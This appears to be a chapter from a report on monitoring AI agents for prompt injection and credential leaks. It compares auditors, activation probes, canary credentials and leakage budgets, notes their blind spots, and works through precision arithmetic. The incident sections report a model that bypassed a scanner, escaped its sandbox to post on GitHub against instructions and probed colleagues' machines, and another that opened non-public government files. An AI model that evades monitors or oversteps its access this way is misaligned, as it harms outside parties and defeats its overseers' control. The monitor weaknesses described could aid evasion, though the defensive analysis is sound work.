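The monitor that Zhang and colleagues built always shows the auditor the task description, however long the run becomes, which suits this case well. It also shows the auditor the agent's recent reasoning, which could be misleading here because an assistant fooled by the false email may write that Dana wants the transfer. And the monitor shortens ordinary tool output to save tokens, so if the mail tool returned a long email with the false instruction near the end, the auditor might never see that instruction.

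If the auditor reads the full email, the text that fooled the assistant might fool it too. AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall tool from section 1, avoids this risk by leaving out tool results. Its language model receives the user's request and the agent's calls, and judges whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. That would be enough to tell Dana's original two runs apart, but not to detect the false accountant.

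Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck's published prompt without training it on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, while the best detector trained on AgentDrift scored 0.52. This suggests that comparing actions with the request carries over to new settings better than learned patterns do, though Meta, which wrote the prompt, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the auditor flagged 88% of successful attacks on AgentDojo. It also flagged 4% of the harmless runs there and 31% of the harmless runs on AgentDrift, over a quarter of which looked suspicious.

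### Three ways to catch a leaking credential

An LLM auditor judges an action that the agent has already proposed. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies a narrower problem, the theft of credentials such as passwords and access keys, and tests three methods that use other evidence. One reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, another plants fake credentials, and the third adds up what the agent reveals over a conversation.

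| Method | What it requires | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The model's hidden states, and examples to train on | Single prompts from public benchmarks | 88% | 1.5% |
| Canary credentials, with a text search | Control over what enters the model's context, and the text of its replies | The same prompts | 30% | 0% |
| Running total of leakage | The secret, the full conversation and a trained scoring model | 50 synthetic conversations | 90% | No false blocks |

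The last row comes from a different test, so its 90% isn't comparable with the figures above it. On the single prompts, the combined system caught 94% of attacks with a 1.8% false alarm rate. Without the probe, it caught 71% with a 0.8% false alarm rate. Companies can't use the probe on a model they reach only through a provider's interface.

### Reading activations before the model writes

The probe is based on the idea that a model's hidden states change when a prompt steers it towards a credential. An attacker can have the model disguise a password in its answer, for instance by encoding it or writing it backwards, but the model draws on the password before disguising it.

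The choice of where to look matters. A language model reads from left to right, so the hidden states at the password itself can't reflect a malicious request that comes later. The probe therefore reads the states at the end of the prompt, after both the password and the request. It does this for the last quarter of the model's layers. For each layer, it measures how far the current state z lies from the average μ of 500 harmless prompts:

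distance = √ Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

The index j runs over the numbers that make up the state, and σⱼ² is the j-th number's normal variance plus a small constant for stability, so a deviation counts for more in a number that is usually steady. This is again anomaly detection, now on the model's internal state. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, then turns the distances into a decision.

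On the open model Qwen-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 and still worked on encodings that text searches missed. Chauhan and Revankar treat this as a laboratory result because they knew where the credentials were and used that knowledge to choose where to read the model's internal states. They also haven't tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a study that gives a reason to be suspicious of any near-perfect probe score, which is that it can reflect incidental differences between the attack and harmless prompts.

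The probe would have a more basic limitation for Dana, because her assistant has to use the bank details in the harmless twin too. A probe that correctly detected this use would fire in both runs.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use or disclose, so its appearance in a reply is strong evidence of a leak. It must look real, or an attacker will skip it. Chauhan and Revankar generate each one from a simple statistical model of which characters tend to follow which in real credentials of the same type. They add random noise to the model's counts so that no single real credential influences the result too much. The agent's tools get the real credentials from a separate store, so the fakes don't interfere with its work.

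If the model can see m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker steals one at random, the chance of detection is:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the text search misses a leaked canary. With two real credentials, eight canaries and β = 0.01, this gives 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell them apart. If something in the context shows which password opens the real database, the attacker can take that one and the canaries are useless.

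The search caught 99% of leaked canaries in a small set of scenarios. Its 30% detection rate on the wider benchmark better indicates how much canaries catch on their own, because a text search can miss an encoded canary and an attack may not touch a canary.

The prototype searches the model's replies but not the arguments of its tool calls, a gap that Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. It would miss step 6 of Dana's case, because the bank details leave as an argument to the email tool. They recommend running the same search on the arguments before the harness carries out each call.

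If the company planted an invented employee in the payroll file, the fake details would show up in the attacker's email, but also in the one Dana ordered, and the accountant might try to pay someone who doesn't exist. A fake password for the payroll system would work better, since neither Dana nor the accountant would need it. It would catch an attacker who collected passwords, though not one who took only the bank details.

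### Adding up small leaks

The running total is meant to catch slow leaks. In section 4, for example, an outsider obtains an eight-digit account number one digit, or about 3.32 bits, at a time. Suppose a monitor allows up to 4 bits per reply and 10 bits per conversation.

| Reply | Bits revealed | Within the limit of 4 per reply? | Running total | Within the limit of 10 in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
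| First digit | 3.32 | Yes | 3.32 | Yes |
| Second digit | 3.32 | Yes | 6.64 | Yes |
| Third digit | 3.32 | Yes | 9.97 | Yes |
| Fourth digit | 3.32 | Yes | 13.29 | **No** |

A monitor with only the per-reply limit would let all eight digits through. The running total exceeds its limit at the fourth digit. If the monitor blocks that reply, the attacker has three digits, and 100,000 possible account numbers remain.

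Real replies don't come with a known number of bits, so Chauhan and Revankar estimate it. They train a scoring model to pick the true secret from a line-up with 16 decoys, using the agent's reply and the conversation so far. If p is the probability it gives to the true secret, the estimated leak is:

leak = log₂(17 × p)

When a reply reveals nothing, the scoring model can do no better than chance, so p = 1/17 and the leak is 0 bits. A reply that reveals the whole secret brings p close to 1 and the leak to about 4.09 bits, the most that one reply can score. With a budget of 10 bits, the system starts removing the most revealing words at 9 bits and blocks the reply at 10. In the example above, it would already have removed the third digit. One reply can't reach 9 bits by itself, so the method can't catch a whole password leaked at once. The probe and the canaries have to catch that.

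Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The running total caught 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn. LlamaGuard, a safety filter that judges each turn separately, caught 12%, and a search for canaries caught 6%. In most of the conversations the running total missed, the leaks came early and ended before the total reached the budget, so an attacker who settles for part of a secret can stop before being flagged.

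They say that the estimate is a warning signal and doesn't guarantee that less than 10 bits has leaked. Its errors also add up over a conversation. If each harmless reply were mistakenly scored at 0.2 bits, the monitor would block a harmless conversation at the fiftieth turn. The test wouldn't have revealed this, because its conversations were shorter and every one contained an attack.

The total also covers only one conversation, so an attacker can reset it by starting another. A company could carry the total across conversations, but the monitor would then need a verified identity for whoever is asking. An outsider who could open new accounts freely would still start from zero with each one.

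## How often monitors are right, and how soon

Dana's company would want to know how many attacks a monitor catches, how much honest work it interrupts, and whether its alarm comes before the bank details have gone. Four measures cover this:

- **Detection rate:** the share of attacks that the monitor flags.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- **Precision:** the share of its alarms that point to a real attack.
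- **Time to detection:** the time from the first unauthorised action to the alarm.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so a false-alarm rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are right.

Average time to detection can also mislead, because it usually includes only the attacks that the monitor caught. A monitor that instantly catches one attack in ten and misses the rest has a better average than one that catches all ten within a minute. For Dana, a more useful figure would be the share of all attacks that the monitor flags before step 6.

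### When attacks are rare

Suppose a provider runs one million traces, of which 100 contain an attack. Its monitor catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless traces. That gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, because there are 999,900 harmless traces to make mistakes on. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true:

precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

More generally, if π is the share of traces that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

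precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as the table shows with detected attacks held at 95.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | about 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

One person spending five minutes per alarm would need about 21 working weeks to review the alarms in the top row. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only one in about 10,500 harmless traces.

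Confirming a false-alarm rate this low takes a very large test. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms, testers would need about 31,500 harmless traces to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 0.0095%. The two-stage monitor with a gate and an LLM auditor had 68 harmless runs in its harder test, and AgentSpy had 32. Tests of that size can't show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough for a million traces, though they can expose a bad monitor.

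A second check on the flagged traces can also raise precision. If it too catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, for a precision of 47%. The mistakes probably are related, though, since a case like Dana's harmless twin could fool both checks.

The rate of 100 attacks per million traces is invented, and the real rate will vary between companies and over time. If an attacker targeted one company and one in a hundred of its traces was an attack, the original monitor's precision there would be 49%, with no change to the monitor.

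### Single actions and whole traces

Some studies score a monitor on each action and others on each trace, and the results can differ a lot. Dana's assistant takes three harmful actions in the attack: it opens the payroll file, passes on the false approval and sends the email. A monitor that flags only the email detects 33% of the harmful actions but 100% of the attacks, and so does one that flags only the opening of the payroll file. Either could prevent the leak if it can block actions. If the monitors can only raise alerts, the alert about the email comes as the email goes out, while the alert about the payroll file gives somebody three minutes to respond, based on the invented times used earlier for the ten-minute rule.

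False alarms add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For traces of this length, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step is therefore almost five times worse than the 1% per trace above. Over a million such traces, it would produce about 48,800 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 0.2%. A run of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

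False alarms within a trace usually won't be independent. If one unusual but legitimate request sets off five alarms in the same trace, the alarms affect fewer traces than the formula predicts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and 50 steps per trace, the share of traces with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every affected trace triggers an alarm at every step, to 5%, if no trace has more than one. Researchers can avoid the guesswork by counting the traces with at least one false alarm and reporting how long the traces were.

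### Why published results are hard to compare

Attacks make up a far larger share of most test sets than of real use. The monitor in the million-trace example would have a precision of 99% on a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless traces. Its F1, the combination of precision and recall that the studies of NeuroTaint, TraceAegis and DriftNet report, would be 0.97 on that set, compared with 0.02 on the million traces.

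AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector that scores 1% of harmless traces above every attack and ranks all the others correctly has an AUROC of 0.99. It can't catch a single attack without also flagging that 1%, so its precision on the million traces would always be below 1%.

Studies also define attacks differently. Suppose a monitor flags a malicious email that the agent read but ignored. One study counts this as a correct detection, while a study that counts only successful attacks may count it as a false alarm or leave the trace out. The probe results in section 2 exclude injections that never succeeded, so they are hard to compare with results for a filter that flags suspicious text.

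In many tests, the monitor's developers know the attacks in advance and can choose rules, labels or training examples to suit them. Results on fixed sets of attacks therefore overstate how well a monitor protects against attackers who adapt to it.

The largest gap may be between recorded and live agents, because a replay can't show what an agent does after a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other people's private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model found a way around it and openly explained that this was its aim. A replay of the first attempt would have counted the block as a success and missed the workaround.

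### A model's results on public GitHub

The same model caused one of the few failures that a developer has described firsthand. OpenAI had built it to work on its own for very long periods and had given staff limited access to it. During one evaluation, the model found an improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the closed test environment), then submitted a pull request.

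Nobody attacked the model, but its mistake resembles an indirect prompt injection because it followed an instruction from a document instead of one from the people in charge. The results it posted were harmless, but the posting also meets the broad definition of exfiltration in section 4 because OpenAI had not authorised the recipients.

OpenAI says it closed the pull request quickly, but doesn't say who noticed it or how long that took. Even a quick response can come too late once something is published. Other participants had seen the pull request before OpenAI closed it, and six later record submissions cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced when another company tested the model on the same contest.

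After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

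The evidence for the new monitor is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The replays may not have repeated the original behaviour, since the model acts differently from run to run and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly.

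OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. In one, the model connected to other machines in its owner's account for no good reason, and tried and failed to reach machines belonging to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI seems to have rated this second action low because the command failed, but the monitor's mistake in letting it through would have been the same if it had worked.

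OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is mildly encouraging, but if the company relies on the monitor to find such cases, it won't know about any that the monitor missed.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI model opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model had trouble finding the figures and went beyond the public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates this portal separately from the systems that hold individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient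 records.

The government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case on 23 November. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian time. The access took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The model opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
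| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The Prime Minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI had a record of the run all along, but its staff found the access only because agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, which prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff went through in September to check OpenAI's account. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might never have been discovered without the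 company's email. The logs were good enough to reconstruct the event, as Zhang and colleagues recommended in section 1, but no monitor on either side used them to raise a timely alarm.

It is still unclear why the government's systems missed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that an investigation would look into this, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The government published the investigation's recommendations in November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

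Once OpenAI knew, it took another 29 days to tell the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice was still unreliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But at the end of September, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, in a statement reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). This matters because an agency can change its passwords if it knows someone has them.

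The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to notify people earlier, even with partial information, and through more than one channel.

An auditor that compares the agent's actions with its task might have missed this case, because the model was looking for exactly the statistics that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI's goal was legitimate, but it had no right to authorise this way of reaching it. Services Australia was the principal responsible for the files, and OpenAI's request doesn't mention any permission from it.

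Even careful investigators sometimes can't tell whether access was authorised. OpenAI's agents also retrieved report settings and aggregate survey statistics from the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the Victorian agency responsible for the data. Anyone calculating a detection rate would have to decide whether to count this retrieval as an incident.

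OpenAI has since further restricted its models' network access and added live monitoring during training and tests, with alarms for unauthorised activity on the internet. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits these changes with a much faster report of a later hack, which OpenAI disclosed to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. It's unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. If they began with the discovery, the case shows that OpenAI notified the government faster but gives little evidence that it detected the hack faster.

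Searching old records is slow and expensive by comparison. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

The Australian government has also asked Services Australia to move the portal's data to a newer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One asks it to "consider" mandatory reporting of such incidents within a time limit, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets no rule or start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* is therefore premature in reporting that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately.

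### Blocking at once or alerting a person

A precision below 1% sounds hopeless for a monitor that blocks actions, but whether it is depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and B the cost of wrongly stopping honest work. Blocking is better than doing nothing when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

With 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, blocking saves money if a leak costs more than about 105 times as much as an interrupted job. If each interruption costs Dana's company $50, the leak has to cost more than about $5,300. Theft of the whole staff's bank details could easily cost more than that, but a mistaken email about delivery times would not.

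The calculation assumes that a block prevents the whole loss. A block prevents less if the agent finds another route, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. Blocks can also show an attacker where the limits are, particularly if the attacker can try repeatedly and see which attempts fail.

Alerting a person avoids most of the lost work, but the person may be slow or wrong. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity among its agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so the alarm prevented nothing, even though the time to detection, as defined above, was short. When the UK AI Security Institute got an alert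 about its own agents a month later, staff stopped the runs within an hour.

A monitor can also hold the action until someone approves it, much as OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session. A false alarm then causes a short delay if someone is there to respond. If the agent is working overnight, the delay may last until morning.

The user is often the best person to ask, because she knows what she requested. Suppose Dana's assistant completes 100 tasks a week, and its monitor has the 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example. She would get about one unnecessary question a week, which is tolerable. A central security team serving 10,000 such users would get about 10,000 a week and know much less about each one.

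But Dana would face only one attack in 10,000 tasks, or about one every two years. By then she would have approved around a hundred harmless requests, and she might well approve the next one without reading it. If the request shows the recipient's address with a warning that it isn't on the company's supplier list, she has a better chance of noticing the attack. She is also the wrong person to ask if somebody has taken over her account, or if she is trying to leak the data herself.

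An alert may be enough for the early steps of a run, as in section 1. An outgoing email or public post is much harder to undo, so it makes sense to ask someone and hold it until they answer, even if most of the questions turn out to be unnecessary.
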